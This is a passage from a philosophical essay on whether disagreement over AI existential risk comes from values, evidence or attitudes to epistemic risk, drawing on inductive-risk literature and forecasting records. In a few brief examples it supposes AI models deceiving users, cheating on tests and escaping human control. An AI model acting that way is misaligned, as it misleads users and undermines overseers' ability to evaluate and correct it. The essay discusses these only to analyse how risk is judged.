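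Some philosophers think the consequences of error also affect the entries in the right-hand column. Even on the ordinary view, people can require less evidence for a cheap measure without changing their credence. *Beware of non evidence based argumentation* takes this approach. It calls for more evidence before any drastic action on AI, but approves of Finland's policy of preparing for unknown crises and supports including hypothetical AI threats in it, because such preparation costs little and helps a great deal in a crisis.

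The duty to give reasons is different, because even a government that was always right about AI would owe an explanation to a company it closed down.

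## Are these judgments values in disguise?

Some philosophers think that the harm a mistake would do can affect how probable a person considers a claim, as well as how much evidence they should demand for it. If so, a sceptic's 0.12% and a worried person's 20% may partly reflect what each of them cares about, even though both present their numbers as estimates of fact.

### From thresholds to priors

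Rudner's argument was about the end of an inquiry, when a scientist decides whether the evidence is strong enough to accept a hypothesis. Heather Douglas extended it to earlier steps. *Values and evidence* (Parker and Winsberg 2017) describes one of her examples, in which a researcher studying whether a chemical causes cancer can't tell whether some tumours are malignant. The researcher might count them as malignant, because wrongly clearing a dangerous chemical would be worse than wrongly condemning a safe one. Douglas thinks this is legitimate if nobody knows which classification would give the most accurate results, each makes different errors likely, and some of those errors would be especially bad.

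People who test AI models face similar choices. A transcript might leave it unclear whether a model was deceiving its user or was only confused. An evaluator who thinks it is worse to miss a deceptive model than to wrongly flag a confused one could count the transcript as deception, and anyone who later sees only the totals will be relying on that decision.

Daniel Steel extended the argument to priors in 2015. As Parker and Winsberg explain, he holds that people often have no exact credences to use in Bayes' rule. They have to choose how to represent their uncertainty, for instance with a uniform or normal distribution, and the consequences of error can influence that choice too.

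The record of safe inventions shows how this could happen. After nine safe categories, the estimated risk from the next one ranged from 0.1% to 9.1%, depending on the starting distribution, and the record doesn't show which distribution is right. Someone who thinks it far worse to understate the risk than to overstate it could for that reason choose the distribution that gives 9.1%, and readers would mistake the figure for a finding.

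A more general argument is that any set of observations fits many theories, so something besides the data must decide between them. Moral and political values are an obvious candidate. Critics reply that a scientist could toss a coin instead. Magnus (2018), in *Science, Values, and the Priority of Evidence*, answers that tossing a coin is also a practical decision. A person who tosses a coin to choose between two restaurants still has reasons for wanting to settle the matter quickly. That is true, but those reasons explain the use of the coin, not the choice of restaurant. Waiting for more evidence is another way to avoid choosing, although Magnus points out that waiting can have serious drawbacks and that nobody can pursue every hypothesis.

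Values can also affect a prior without anyone noticing. A person who dreads extinction may look harder for ways AI could cause it, and a person whose career depends on AI may look harder for mistakes in the argument. Base rates differ so much between reference classes that either person can shift their prior substantially, without believing anything absurd, by finding the convenient comparison slightly more natural than the others. This is easy to miss because it feels like noticing a resemblance.

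### Leaving the values to someone else

Jeffrey wanted scientists to report probabilities and let others decide whether to accept a hypothesis. He considered having scientists accept hypotheses by the strictest standard any user might need, but he thought that standard would be wrong for everyone with less at stake. A single probability can serve users with very different stakes. For example, a government considering a cheap emergency plan and one considering a ban can both use an estimate of 0.5% for an AI catastrophe.

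A defender of Jeffrey can treat the doubtful tumours similarly. Suppose counting them all as malignant gives a 90% chance of a positive result if the chemical causes cancer and a 45% chance if it doesn't. A positive result then has a likelihood ratio of 2. Under a stricter classification the chances might be 60% and 10%, which gives a ratio of 6. The researcher may have chosen the method out of fear of cancer, but a reader who knows which method was used can apply the ratio that goes with it.

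Jeffrey admitted that his view had "great difficulties". It needs a satisfactory theory of how strongly evidence supports a hypothesis. This difficulty is serious for AI risk, because much of the disagreement is about how strongly the evidence supports a catastrophe. His view also looks nothing like ordinary science, because books on electrodynamics list Maxwell's equations as laws without attaching probabilities to them. That hardly matters for AI risk, where forecasters already report probabilities. Hatchwell (2024), in *Individual values and inductive risk*, offers a new defence of Jeffrey's reply, using recent work on how to model rational belief.

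Rudner objected that reporting a probability already means accepting a hypothesis, and Jeffrey answered that scientists should not accept that hypothesis either. Magnus puts the objection more practically. A scientist can report a range instead of an exact figure, and a wider range is less likely to be wrong but also less useful. A range from 0 to 1 can't be wrong, but it is useless. Choosing how much to hedge therefore involves weighing the harm of being wrong against the harm of being unhelpful.

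This is a good point about what people should announce, but a less convincing explanation of the dispute over AI. In the adversarial collaboration, the final forecasts of the sceptics and the concerned participants did not overlap, so the two groups were not giving wider and narrower ranges around the same figure.

The philosopher Isaac Levi also defended the neutrality of science, but according to Audi (1982), in *Philosophy Of Science On The Moral Neutrality Of Scientific Acceptance*, he thought abandoning acceptance would avoid one problem only by running into another. Levi agreed with Rudner that scientists accept hypotheses, but denied that accepting one means choosing to act on it for some particular purpose. He held that inquiry has its own rules of inference, and that a scientist committed to them needs no further value judgments to apply them. Audi gives the example of someone who,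 as a scientist, accepts that a drug is not toxic but, as a responsible person, refuses to support its general use until there have been more tests.

In that early reply, Levi did not say whether the rules of inquiry set the same threshold for every investigator. If they don't, two people assessing AI risk could both follow the rules and reach different conclusions. In *Does inductive risk make the value-free ideal of science untenable?*, Uygun-Tunc and Tunc (2025) have more confidence in science's internal standards. They point out that a threshold for statistical significance only helps to decide whether an experiment has detected something, while scientists accept a theory after various methods have ruled out its rivals. They also argue that if evidence and scientific standards cannot solve a problem, adding moral values does not make it easier to solve.

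Their account fits medical research better than it fits forecasts of superhuman AI. Nobody can test such a system by several independent methods before it exists, so a person could follow every standard they describe and still not know which prior to start from.

Dressel, in *Inductive risk*, asks whether even a perfect scientist would need moral values. This imaginary scientist knows all the available evidence, reasons without bias and puts the advancement of science first. Suppose the scientist must decide whether to use a certain model, and *p* is the probability that using it will lead to true results. Using it can produce a truth or an error. Not using it can miss a truth or avert an error. If *U* is the expected value of each outcome, the scientist should use the model when *p* exceeds the threshold

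*t* = [*U*(averted error) − *U*(error)] / [*U*(averted error) − *U*(error) + *U*(truth) − *U*(missed truth)].

Each *U* can combine scientific benefits with social ones. Suppose a true result is worth 1 to science, a false one −1, and not using the model 0. The threshold is then 1/2. Now suppose a true result is also worth 1 to society and a false one −9. If the scientist gives science and society equal weight, a true result is still worth 1 but a false one is worth −5. Concern for society therefore raises the threshold to 5/6, or about 83%, without changing *p*.

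Dressel also considers whether values might be hidden in *p*. He grants that the probability of a harmful climate "impact" depends on what people count as an impact, and therefore on what they think is worth protecting. The same is true of the probability of an "existential catastrophe". But once people agree on a definition, he argues, the scientist needs no further moral judgment to estimate *p*. He concludes that a perfect scientist can do without non-epistemic values, at least in the sense that matters to defenders of value-free science.

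He does think the perfect scientist should use moral values to break ties, when two options are equally good for science but one is better for society. Such ties are more common in young fields and when the evidence is too thin to give an exact probability.

Dressel's argument shows how someone who has a probability can keep the stakes out of it. People who disagree about AI mostly can't agree on how to get the probability in the first place. They also have limited time and knowledge, unlike the perfect scientist.

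### Values built into models

Parker and Winsberg take up the case of real scientists. Their target is the reply that Jeffrey made popular, that a scientist can use Bayes' rule to work out probabilities and leave values to policymakers. They accept that an ideal reasoner with unlimited computing power could do this. Such a reasoner would calculate

P(*H* | *e*, *B*),

the probability of a hypothesis *H* given new evidence *e* and all background knowledge *B*. For something as complicated as the atmosphere, nobody can. Scientists calculate P(*H* | *e*, *B*′) instead, where *B*′ leaves out some of what they know and replaces some of the rest with a simplified computer model.

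How developers simplify a weather model depends partly on what they care about. A national weather service will work harder to remove errors in its forecasts of rainfall at home than in its forecasts of wind high above Antarctica. Developers with other priorities would have built a somewhat different model and obtained somewhat different probabilities from the same knowledge.

Parker and Winsberg think it is often impossible to correct for this. Developers add to a large model over many years. They may represent one process in a way that happens to compensate for errors in an older part of the model, so that replacing the older part with a more accurate one makes the forecasts worse. After enough of these adjustments, nobody knows what the model would have predicted if its developers had had different priorities. This part of the argument builds on work about climate models by Justin Biddle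 and Winsberg, among others.

This argument requires only that developers want their model to be more accurate about some quantities than others, whereas Steel's requires someone to prefer false alarms to missed dangers. As a result, the developers' values have no predictable direction of influence. For example, a German agency that cares about rain in Hamburg doesn't make its model more likely to predict rain there by caring about it.

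People who call an AI forecast a value in disguise usually mean that it is high because the forecaster is worried, or low because the forecaster likes technology. Parker and Winsberg's argument supports only the weaker claim that the forecast would have been higher or lower if people had thought other questions more important.

It is unclear how much this matters for AI. Most estimates of AI risk come from short lists of steps, not from giant simulations. Someone who cares mainly about extinction may divide a violent takeover into six steps and treat a slow loss of human control as one, which is the same kind of simplification. But because the list is short, another person can add the missing steps and recalculate in an afternoon. The forecaster's intuition is harder to correct. Parker and Winsberg warn that experts who have worked with particular models for years find it difficult to think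 about the subject without them.

### When the data do not decide

Machine learning is a good test of the argument that values must fill the gap left by data, because a learning program has to go beyond its examples and its designers have to decide how. Sterkenburg's *Values in Machine Learning* examines two versions of the argument. Gabbrielle Johnson argues that the designers' assumptions cannot be purely epistemic, since the reasons for adopting them depend on social and political circumstances. Ravit Dotan relies on the *no-free-lunch theorems*, which show that no learning method does well in every possible situation.

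A small example illustrates these theorems. A program sees three answers, each yes or no, and has to predict a fourth. Whatever the first three are, one of the 16 possible sequences of four answers continues with yes and another with no. Averaged over all 16, every method of prediction is right half the time. Dotan concludes that people cannot choose between hypotheses on accuracy alone unless they make further assumptions, and that non-epistemic values are natural candidates for guiding that choice.

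Sterkenburg agrees that learning needs assumptions but doesn't think this shows that the assumptions are values. An assumption can just be a belief about the subject. Suppose a chemist examines one sample of a salt and expects all other samples to have the same crystal form. This inference relies on the principle that each crystalline substance has one characteristic form, which the chemist adopts because it seems true.

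Averaging over the 16 sequences also means assuming that all of them are equally likely, which would make the past no guide to the future. Sterkenburg notes that Dotan needs only the weaker point that some assumption is necessary, and nobody disputes that.

Johnson connects her argument to Hume's doubt that we can justify expecting the future to resemble the past. Sterkenburg replies that if Hume was right, moral values cannot justify that expectation either. A commitment to equality, for example, gives us no reason to expect the next salt crystal to look like the last one.

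He concedes that people who build these programs rely on background knowledge and make choices that the evidence does not force on them. One of his examples is a system for reading handwritten digits that Yann LeCun and colleagues developed in 1989. They built in some knowledge about images, such as that a detector useful in one part of an image is probably useful in other parts. They also chose a way of measuring errors that suited their training method, and they used digits from post passing through Buffalo, New York, which meant judging that this handwriting was representative enough.

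Sterkenburg concludes that real designs always involve both kinds of reason, and that defining a problem is hard to separate from solving it. He leaves open whether convenience belongs in the same category as moral and social values. This matters when applying his conclusion to AI risk, because a forecaster might use a Beta distribution to make the algebra easy. That choice is not purely epistemic, but it is hardly evidence of a hidden moral view.

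The choice of a reference class may also rest on a factual belief rather than a value. The historical record doesn't settle whether AI should be compared with electricity, but a sceptic may choose that comparison because they believe organisations always take decades to learn how to use a new technology. To show that the choice reflects a value instead, a critic needs evidence about the sceptic. It would be suspicious, for example, if the sceptic expected slow change when discussing AI's dangers and fast change when discussing its benefits.

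### The forecaster who says 5%

Suppose Nora puts the chance that AI will cause human extinction by 2100 at 5%, while a colleague with the same evidence puts it at 0.5%. Nora has young children and thinks extinction would be the worst possible outcome. Someone who calls her 5% a value in disguise might mean that her values caused the estimate, that they are supposed to justify it, or that nobody could have made it without being influenced by values.

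Nora's values may well have caused her judgment. Sterkenburg, following the philosopher Zina Ward, regards such causal claims as too easy to be interesting, because some value influences every decision to study anything. If Nora had not cared about extinction, she might never have looked into AI. Fear might also have led her to read widely, and she might then have found a good argument.

Her fear matters if it has made her a worse judge of the evidence, and other people can investigate whether it has. They could collect 400 unrelated events that she gave a 5% chance, 200 that she dreaded and 200 that she had no feelings about. If her forecasts are accurate, about ten in each group should happen. If ten of the neutral events happen and only one of the dreaded ones does, fear is probably inflating her estimates, and she should lower her figure for AI. Her colleague should take the same test,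 especially if he works for an AI company.

The claim that Nora's values justify the 5% is much harder to defend. Suppose extinction would be a loss of 1,000 units, and a precaution that removes the risk completely would be a loss of 1. At 0.5%, the expected loss from extinction is 5, so she should already take the precaution. If she raises her estimate to 5% because extinction would be so terrible, the expected loss becomes 50. She has then counted the size of the loss twice, and she would accept a loss of up to 50 units for protection that is worth 5. The stakes are a reason to act on the lower estimate, and multiplying the loss by that estimate already accounts for them in full.

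Jeffrey's criticism of minimax points to another problem. The statistician Abraham Wald had shown that, under some weak conditions, a person who follows minimax chooses as if they had started from the least favourable prior. People have different things to lose, so each would be assuming that the world is the worst possible one for them. Jeffrey objected that this makes nature implausibly sensitive to human likes and dislikes. Suppose Nora's neighbour has an incurable disease and dreads a future in which AI stays too weak to find a treatment. If dread were a reason for belief, Nora should expect more powerful AI than her neighbour does, even though they have read the same research.

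The case is less clear if Nora has no exact credence. Suppose the evidence leaves her with a range from 0.5% to 5% and doesn't favour either end. Dressel's view of ties suggests that she could then choose a figure for an emergency plan based on the stakes. This would justify planning for 5%, but it would give her no reason to think 5% was closer to the truth. When she advises other people, she should report the whole range and explain why she plans for the top of it, because they may have different things at stake.

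The remaining claim is that nobody could have kept Nora's values out of her estimate. Parker and Winsberg give this some support. Her priorities influenced what she read and which steps she thought about carefully, and nobody can say exactly what figure she would have reached with other priorities. But this does not mean that it would have been lower. If she had cared mostly about unemployment, she might have read two alarming articles about extinction and said 10%. Winsberg has argued elsewhere that in practice people cannot cleanly separate their credences from their values. Sterkenburg notes that the two can still be different things. People can therefore still ask whether a consideration is a reason to believe a number or only a reason to act on it.

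Coarser reporting can reduce the influence of priorities. Parker and Winsberg discuss the scale used by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which groups probabilities into a few broad categories. Estimates of 2% and 3% would both be "extremely unlikely" on this scale, so a shift from one to the other would not change the reported category. Nora's 5% would be "unlikely" and her colleague's 0.5% would be "exceptionally unlikely", so their disagreement would remain.

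Nora and her colleague could find out how much of the gap between their estimates comes from their priorities by exchanging models. Each would fill in the other's list of steps with their own probabilities. If each gets roughly the other's answer, the gap came mostly from what they chose to model. If they remain a factor of ten apart on both lists, their choice of steps does not explain it.

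## Are they judgments about evidence, or a third kind of judgment?

If Nora's and her colleague's estimates still differ by a factor of ten after they exchange models, their priorities probably don't explain the gap. They may judge the evidence differently, in which case at least one of them judges it badly. Or their starting points and standards may be a third kind of judgment, which evidence alone cannot correct.

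### Old evidence inside new priors

People usually form a prior after seeing a great deal of evidence, although it sounds like a guess made before seeing any. A doctor who thinks a new patient's cough is probably harmless is relying on thousands of earlier coughs, few of which the doctor could describe.

Half-forgotten evidence of this kind could produce very large gaps. In the adversarial collaboration, the median concerned participant's odds of catastrophe were about 208 times the median sceptic's. Suppose two people once agreed on 20%, and one of them then noticed eight unrelated things, each twice as likely if no catastrophe was coming as if one was. Together, these would divide that person's odds by 256, lowering their probability to about 0.1%. None of the eight would have seemed decisive, and the person might struggle to list them.

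People whose priors differ for this reason should be able to resolve the difference by sharing what they know. The participants in the collaboration spent eight weeks doing something close to that and hardly changed their views, so evidence they could put into words probably wasn't the main cause of their disagreement. The main cause might be experience they couldn't put into words, such as a forecaster's sense of how often dramatic predictions fail.

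But a prior can't consist entirely of old evidence, because the doctor also needs a reason to treat earlier patients as a guide to new ones. The philosopher John Norton thinks facts supply this reason too. According to his *material theory of induction*, there is no universal rule for generalising, and facts about each subject justify the generalisations people make within it. A chemist can measure the melting point of one sample of bismuth and expect every other sample to melt at the same temperature, because bismuth is an element. The same inference fails for wax, because "wax" covers many different mixtures.

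In *Epistemic Virtues and Epistemic Values*, Norton extends the theory to qualities such as simplicity. Seen from the earth, the planets appear to wobble in step with one another. Copernicus could explain all the wobbles by one motion, the earth's, while Ptolemy's followers had to treat the coordination as a coincidence. Astronomers praised the simplicity and harmony of Copernicus's system, but Norton holds that such words stand in for background facts, and that these facts are what support the conclusion.

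He therefore objects to calling these criteria "values". People prize values for their own sake, whereas scientists use simplicity to get closer to the truth. Communities can also choose their values, but not which criteria will succeed. Reading entrails is a bad way to predict the future because of what the world is like, and no community could improve it by valuing it more.

On this account, a sceptic who assumes that the world changes slowly and a worried person who assumes that intelligence brings power both rely on supposed facts. One assumption will turn out to be a better guide to AI than the other, so the dispute is about evidence even if neither person has enough of it. This seems right but incomplete. Chemists had to learn a lot about elements before they could generalize from one sample of bismuth. Nobody has learned the corresponding facts about minds more capable than our own,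 and Norton's theory doesn't cover what to assume in the meantime.

### When shared evidence produces agreement

Bayesians have a reason to hope that shared evidence will overcome differences in priors. In 1962 the statisticians David Blackwell and Lester Dubins proved a theorem about the *merging of opinions*. Suppose two people observe the same endless stream of data and update by Bayes' rule. If neither gives zero probability to anything the other thinks possible, each should be certain that their predictions about the rest of the stream will eventually become almost identical.

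Suppose three people want to know what share of new AI models will cheat on a certain test, and the true share is 30%. The first has a uniform prior. The second has a Beta(1, 99) prior, which starts at 1% and takes a lot of data to shift. The third is completely certain that the share is 1%. If exactly 30% of the models they see cheat, their estimates change like this:

| Models tested | Uniform prior | Beta(1, 99) prior | Certain of 1% |
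|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 1% | 1% |
| 10 | 33% | 3.6% | 1% |
| 100 | 30% | 16% | 1% |
| 1,000 | 30% | 27% | 1% |

The second person reaches the same point, but needs about a thousand models. The third person's probability stays at zero, because zero multiplied by any likelihood ratio is zero. Few people claim that much certainty about AI, but someone who has never thought of a possibility can accidentally give it zero probability, for instance by leaving it off a list of ways humans might lose control.

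The theorem also guarantees agreement only in the long run, and it gives no figure for how long that is. An existential catastrophe will happen at most once, and extinction would leave nobody to update. Two people could make identical predictions about everything that happens until 2060 and still disagree about whether a catastrophe will happen in 2061. It is realistic to hope that opinions will merge about things that happen many times, such as cheating on tests, but much less so about an existential catastrophe.

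### How the forecasters have done

If epistemic standards are tools for finding the truth, people can score them by their results. The Forecasting Research Institute did some of this scoring in September 2025, when 38 of the 172 questions in its 2022 tournament had answers. Its summary, *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*, gives the probabilities that each group of forecasters had assigned to four results in AI. Three of these are scores on the standard tests MATH (competition problems), MMLU (knowledge of many subjects) and QuALITY (understanding long texts).

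| What happened | Domain experts | Superforecasters | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 21.4% | 9.3% | 2.3 |
| Score reached on MMLU | 25% | 7.2% | 3.5 |
| Score reached on QuALITY | 43.5% | 20.1% | 2.2 |
| Gold-medal standard at the mathematical olympiad | 8.6% | 2.3% | 3.7 |

The last column shows how strongly each result favours the experts as guides to AI progress. If the four results were independent, multiplying the ratios would give about 65, which is strong evidence. But all four came from the same improvement in language models. Counting them as a single surprise means comparing the groups' averages, 24.6% and 9.7%, which gives a ratio of only about 2.5. The right figure is somewhere between 2.5 and 65.

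Across all 38 questions, however, the two groups were about equally accurate. Both expected green technology to advance much faster than it did, though the superforecasters were closer. Their median forecast for the 2024 price of hydrogen made with renewable electricity was $4.50 a kilogram, and the experts' was $3.50. The actual price was $7.50.

Individual forecasters in both groups also failed to beat two simple algorithms, one that predicted no change and one that extended the current trend. The institute attributes this partly to questions about rare events that didn't happen and quantities that change slowly. The sceptics' assumption that the world changes slowly therefore did well across the tournament but badly on AI. Norton's theory would predict this if the assumption stands in for facts about particular subjects and the facts about hydrogen plants differ from those about language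 models.

More recent results support the same conclusion. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compared forecasts with 18 months of progress. Superforecasters and the general public underestimated progress most, and AI experts did somewhat better. Company leaders were a little too optimistic, since what they expected within six months tended to take six to 18 months. In a December 2024 survey of over a thousand AI researchers, the median forecast for when AI would solve an open mathematical problem such as a Millennium Prize problem was about 2054. By October 2026, AI had solved hundreds of important open problems.

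Most forecasters correctly predicted that AI would not yet have large effects on GDP or employment. So far, expectations of slow change have been poor predictions of AI's capabilities but reasonably good predictions of its economic effects.

### The forecasts of November 2026

That month several well-known forecasters from the AI Futures Project changed their minds about when AI would surpass people. The group had earlier published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI goes from automating programming to superintelligence during 2027. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all now expect AI that can replace the best human AI researchers to arrive in 2027, unless companies deliberately slow down. Less than three months earlier, Daniel Kokotajlo, who expected it soonest, gave it an even chance of arriving before 2029.

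Their main reason was METR's estimate that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as it used to, with AI responsible for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. They calculated that AI alone had sped up progress by a factor of 1.7. In Kokotajlo's version of their model, a speed-up that large by November had less than a 4% chance. They then kept only the simulated futures that matched the new figure, and the median date for the milestone was February 2027. Futures that also matched a smaller speed-up in May gave later dates.

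The group had previously moved its forecasts later. The AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* records Kokotajlo's median moving from 2028 in April 2025 to around 2030 that November, because progress seemed slower than in the scenario. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found progress at about 65% of the predicted pace, later revised to about 75%. By the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo's date for automated programming had moved earlier again, from late 2029 to mid-2028. These medians are for slightly different milestones, but forecasters who revise their dates in both directions as data arrive are treating the date as a question of evidence.

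Others changed their estimates too. Croxton (2026) reported in *'I was seriously wrong'* that experts thought superintelligent AI might arrive as soon as 2027. Sentinel, a forecasting group, had earlier estimated that AI much better than the best human at every cognitive task would arrive between 2028 and 2050, with a middle estimate of 2031. Dwarkesh Patel had thought superintelligence was at least most of a decade away, but in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (Patel, 2026), he expects AI at least as good as the best human experts in every field by 2030, and possibly by 2027.

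METR's finding influenced Patel, and so did the speed at which AI had gone from struggling with school math competitions to solving famous open problems. Using this progress as evidence about AI research requires a view about how similar the two fields are. The philosopher Toby Ord points out that AI has shown very little ability to ask powerful questions or open up new fields of mathematics. Patel replies that this matters less in AI research, where companies mainly care whether a method works and don't need to understand why. The news changed Patel's mind only because he also accepted a comparison between mathematics and AI research that someone else might reject.

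Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, had seen much the same news and kept 2040 as his median forecast for full automation. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, a discussion hosted by Patel (2026), Erdil gave about a 20% chance that AI would outdo every human expert before 2029, while Kokotajlo gave more than 50%. They disagree mainly about whether AI systems that improve AI research could, with a fixed supply of computers, keep accelerating progress until it had grown by many orders of magnitude. Erdil thinks the evidence doesn't justify high confidence that they could.

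Scoring their other forecasts might not show which of them is right. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* notes that a person can expect rapid gains on benchmarks and still expect human-level AI to take a long time, because they think benchmarks are a poor guide to it. It gives Eli Lifland and Erdil as an example. Two such people could agree about every benchmark score and still disagree about when human-level AI will arrive.

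Still, their remaining difference is modest. Kokotajlo's odds are about four times Erdil's, while the medians in the adversarial collaboration differed by a factor of 208. Both men also thought the situation called for serious planning on either view. Much of the disagreement, at least on timelines, seems to respond to evidence.

### What fast progress implies about danger

People who correctly predicted how fast AI would advance are not necessarily right about its risks. Norton points out that if a hypothesis joins a claim in astronomy to an unrelated claim in economics, confirming the first gives no support to the second unless some further fact connects them. "AI will advance quickly and escape human control" also joins two claims, and benchmark results directly confirm only the first.

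Rapid progress might increase risk by leaving less time to test each system. This is a good reason for some additional worry, but the two sides can reasonably disagree about how much. In the adversarial collaboration, the median sceptic already gave powerful AI a 90% chance of arriving by 2100. If that person became certain it would arrive by then and changed nothing else, their estimate of an existential catastrophe would rise only from 0.12% to 0.13%.

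The dates matter more for the wider set of bad outcomes, such as the death of half of humanity. Sceptics thought these outcomes much more likely over a thousand years than before 2100. If changes they expected in the 2400s happen in the 2040s, much of the later risk may also come earlier.

The tournament's data also don't show which estimates of risk to trust. Participants' accuracy on the questions resolved so far was almost uncorrelated with their beliefs about long-term risks. Most of those questions had nothing to do with AI, so this is weak evidence that accuracy is irrelevant. But it does mean that neither worried people nor sceptics can yet point to a better overall record.

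### Can two people with the same evidence both be reasonable?

When no record can decide between two standards, permissivists say that both may be rational. Roger White argues against them in *Epistemic Permissiveness* (2005). Suppose a juror's evidence made it equally rational to believe that the defendant is guilty and to believe that the defendant is innocent. The juror could then take a pill that produced one of these beliefs at random, and either belief would be rational. This is obviously no way to reach a verdict, so White concludes that evidence never permits both beliefs.

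Miriam Schoenfield, in *Permission to Believe* (2014), replies that people evaluate evidence by their own standards, which they think are likely to lead to the truth. A juror whose standards support guilt would think the pill had a good chance of producing an error. From the juror's point of view, the belief isn't arbitrary, even if someone with other standards could reasonably reach the opposite verdict.

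This is a good reply for standards that have a track record. It works less well for superhuman AI, because sceptics and worried people who trust their own standards there both get that confidence from other subjects, and each can see that the other is doing so.

Thomas Kelly's *Evidence Can Be Permissive* (2013) defends permissivism with more modest cases. Two people study the same information about an election, and one is slightly more confident than the other that the Democrat will win. It would be strange to insist that one of them must be irrational, so it is plausible that the same evidence can permit both 70% and 72%. But someone could accept Kelly's example and still think that a gap as large as the one between 0.12% and 20% shows that somebody has made a mistake.

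If uniqueness is true, argument could in principle bring the parties to agreement by exposing the mistake. If permissivism is true, argument will move them only as far as their own standards require, and after that both can reasonably go on disagreeing. The collaboration's participants still disagreed at the end, which fits either view, since people also go on disagreeing when they can't find the mistake.

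### Attitudes to being wrong

Kelly discusses one possible source of permissible differences, drawn from William James. In *The Will to Believe* (1896), James pointed out that seeking truth and avoiding error are separate aims. Someone who believes nothing avoids every error but also misses every truth, so people have to strike a balance. This balance concerns how bad it is to be wrong, apart from any harm that results. Nora could dread human extinction and still be quite relaxed about holding false beliefs.

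Richard Pettigrew builds a theory of priors on this idea in *Epistemic Risk and the Demands of Rationality* (2022). A simple case shows how it works. A credence *x* in a claim scores 1 − (1 − *x*)² for accuracy if the claim is true and 1 − *x*² if it is false. Before there is any evidence, a person puts a weight *λ* on the better of these two scores and 1 − *λ* on the worse. If *x* is above 1/2, the better score comes when the claim is true, so the value of the credence is

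*λ*[1 − (1 − *x*)²] + (1 − *λ*)(1 − *x*²).

The slope of this expression is 2(*λ* − *x*), so if *λ* is more than 1/2, the value is highest at *x* = *λ*. By symmetry, 1 − *λ* does equally well. If *λ* is 1/2 or less, the best credence is 1/2, so a cautious person starts at 50%. A bolder person with a *λ* of 0.8 can start at either 80% or 20%.

To start at 0.12%, a sceptic would need a *λ* of 0.9988, which would equally justify starting at 99.88%. In this simple case, a person's attitude to error determines how far from the middle they may start, but not in which direction. The direction could come from how they divide up the possibilities. For example, a very cautious person who treats extinction as one of a thousand possible futures, and treats them all alike, will start at 0.1%.

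Attitudes to *epistemic risk* (the risk of holding inaccurate beliefs) are good candidates for a third kind of judgment, because they are neither evidence about AI nor views about what would be good for the world. But they affect only people's priors, and everyone then updates by the same rule. The theory predicts that argument won't persuade a bold person to be cautious, but new evidence should still change the beliefs of bold and cautious people alike. It also doesn't explain why someone would be bold about AI and cautious about everything else, so a sceptic who is sure only about AI probably has some other reason.

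### Stances and deep disagreements

Bas van Fraassen argues in *The Empirical Stance* (2002) that empiricism is a broader kind of commitment. He calls it a *stance*, a cluster of attitudes, commitments and values that is not itself a belief about the world. Empiricists say that people should learn about the world from experience and distrust grand explanations that go beyond it. If this were a factual claim, empiricists would have to investigate its denial with an open mind, like any other hypothesis, and could hardly use the claim to dismiss metaphysics in advance.

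Some sceptics seem to have a stance towards theory. When Blake said that "reality usually overwhelms theory", he may have been making a claim about how often theories fail, in which case he should be willing to count the failures and change his mind if there were fewer than he expected. Or he may have been expressing a stance, that untested theories will not persuade him however well such theories have done in the past. The easiest way to tell which he meant is to ask what would change his mind.

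A critic can show that a sceptic applies a stance inconsistently, for instance by distrusting theories of disaster but trusting theories of economic growth. The critic can also point out the stance's disadvantages, such as learning about a new danger too late, but can't refute it with a fact about AI. Van Fraassen thinks that emotion plays a part when people change their stance, as in scientific revolutions, so he would expect argument to change people's stances only rarely, and then suddenly.

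Robert Fogelin is more pessimistic. In *The Logic of Deep Disagreements* (1985), he observes that ordinary arguments depend on shared beliefs and shared ways of settling questions. For example, two people who disagree about when a train leaves can look at the timetable. In a *deep disagreement*, the parties disagree about the framework they would normally use to settle the question. Fogelin's examples include abortion and racial quotas. He predicts that arguments cannot resolve such disputes, although other kinds of persuasion may change people's minds.

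The AI dispute as a whole doesn't look that deep. Both sides in the collaboration estimated probabilities, agreed on what an evaluation of dangerous abilities would have to show, and said how the result would change their views. Kokotajlo and Patel changed their dates within weeks of a new measurement. Parts of the dispute may be deeper, such as whether a long chain of reasoning about untested machines can ever justify alarm. But those parts may only be unresolved so far, and Fogelin offers no quick way to tell whether a disagreement can be resolved.

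There seems to be a third kind of judgment, though it covers less than its defenders might hope. It concerns how boldly to begin and what to rely on when no method has a track record. Once a method has one, ignoring that record is an ordinary mistake about evidence.

### A clash of worldviews?

Several writers think that the two sides see AI so differently that comparing individual arguments misses the point. Samuel, in *The AI doomers are not making an argument. They're selling a worldview*, likens the debate to the drawing that can be seen as either a duck or a rabbit. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares think that superintelligence would almost certainly kill everyone, and Samuel found their arguments alarmingly compelling. The arguments for treating AI as normal technology then seemed compelling too, but Samuel struggled to consider both views at once. Samuel, who has training in philosophy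 and doesn't usually have this trouble, took this as a clue that the two sides hold different worldviews.

A *worldview*, in Samuel's sense, combines basic assumptions, evidence and ways of interpreting it, methods of prediction, and values. Because these parts fit together, a reader may not notice that one of them is faulty. But the feeling of a flip is a weak clue, since a juror who hears the prosecution and then the defence may feel it too, even if the lawyers disagree only about who was driving the car.

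*A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, by Narayanan and Kapoor, gives better evidence. It describes conversations in which the two sides failed to agree even on which questions mattered. When people from the *AI 2027* group ask what 2027 will look like, Narayanan and Kapoor answer that it will be much like 2025. The questioners then ask about 2035 or 2045, and regard the lack of a detailed scenario as a defect. Narayanan and Kapoor think writing such scenarios is meaningful only within the questioners' worldview.

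Scott Alexander, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, thinks much depends on whether AI can improve itself, and was surprised that *AI as Normal Technology* hardly mentioned the possibility. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who wrote that paper, reply that self-improvement wouldn't lead to superintelligence, because the main obstacles to building and deploying powerful AI lie outside the AI systems.

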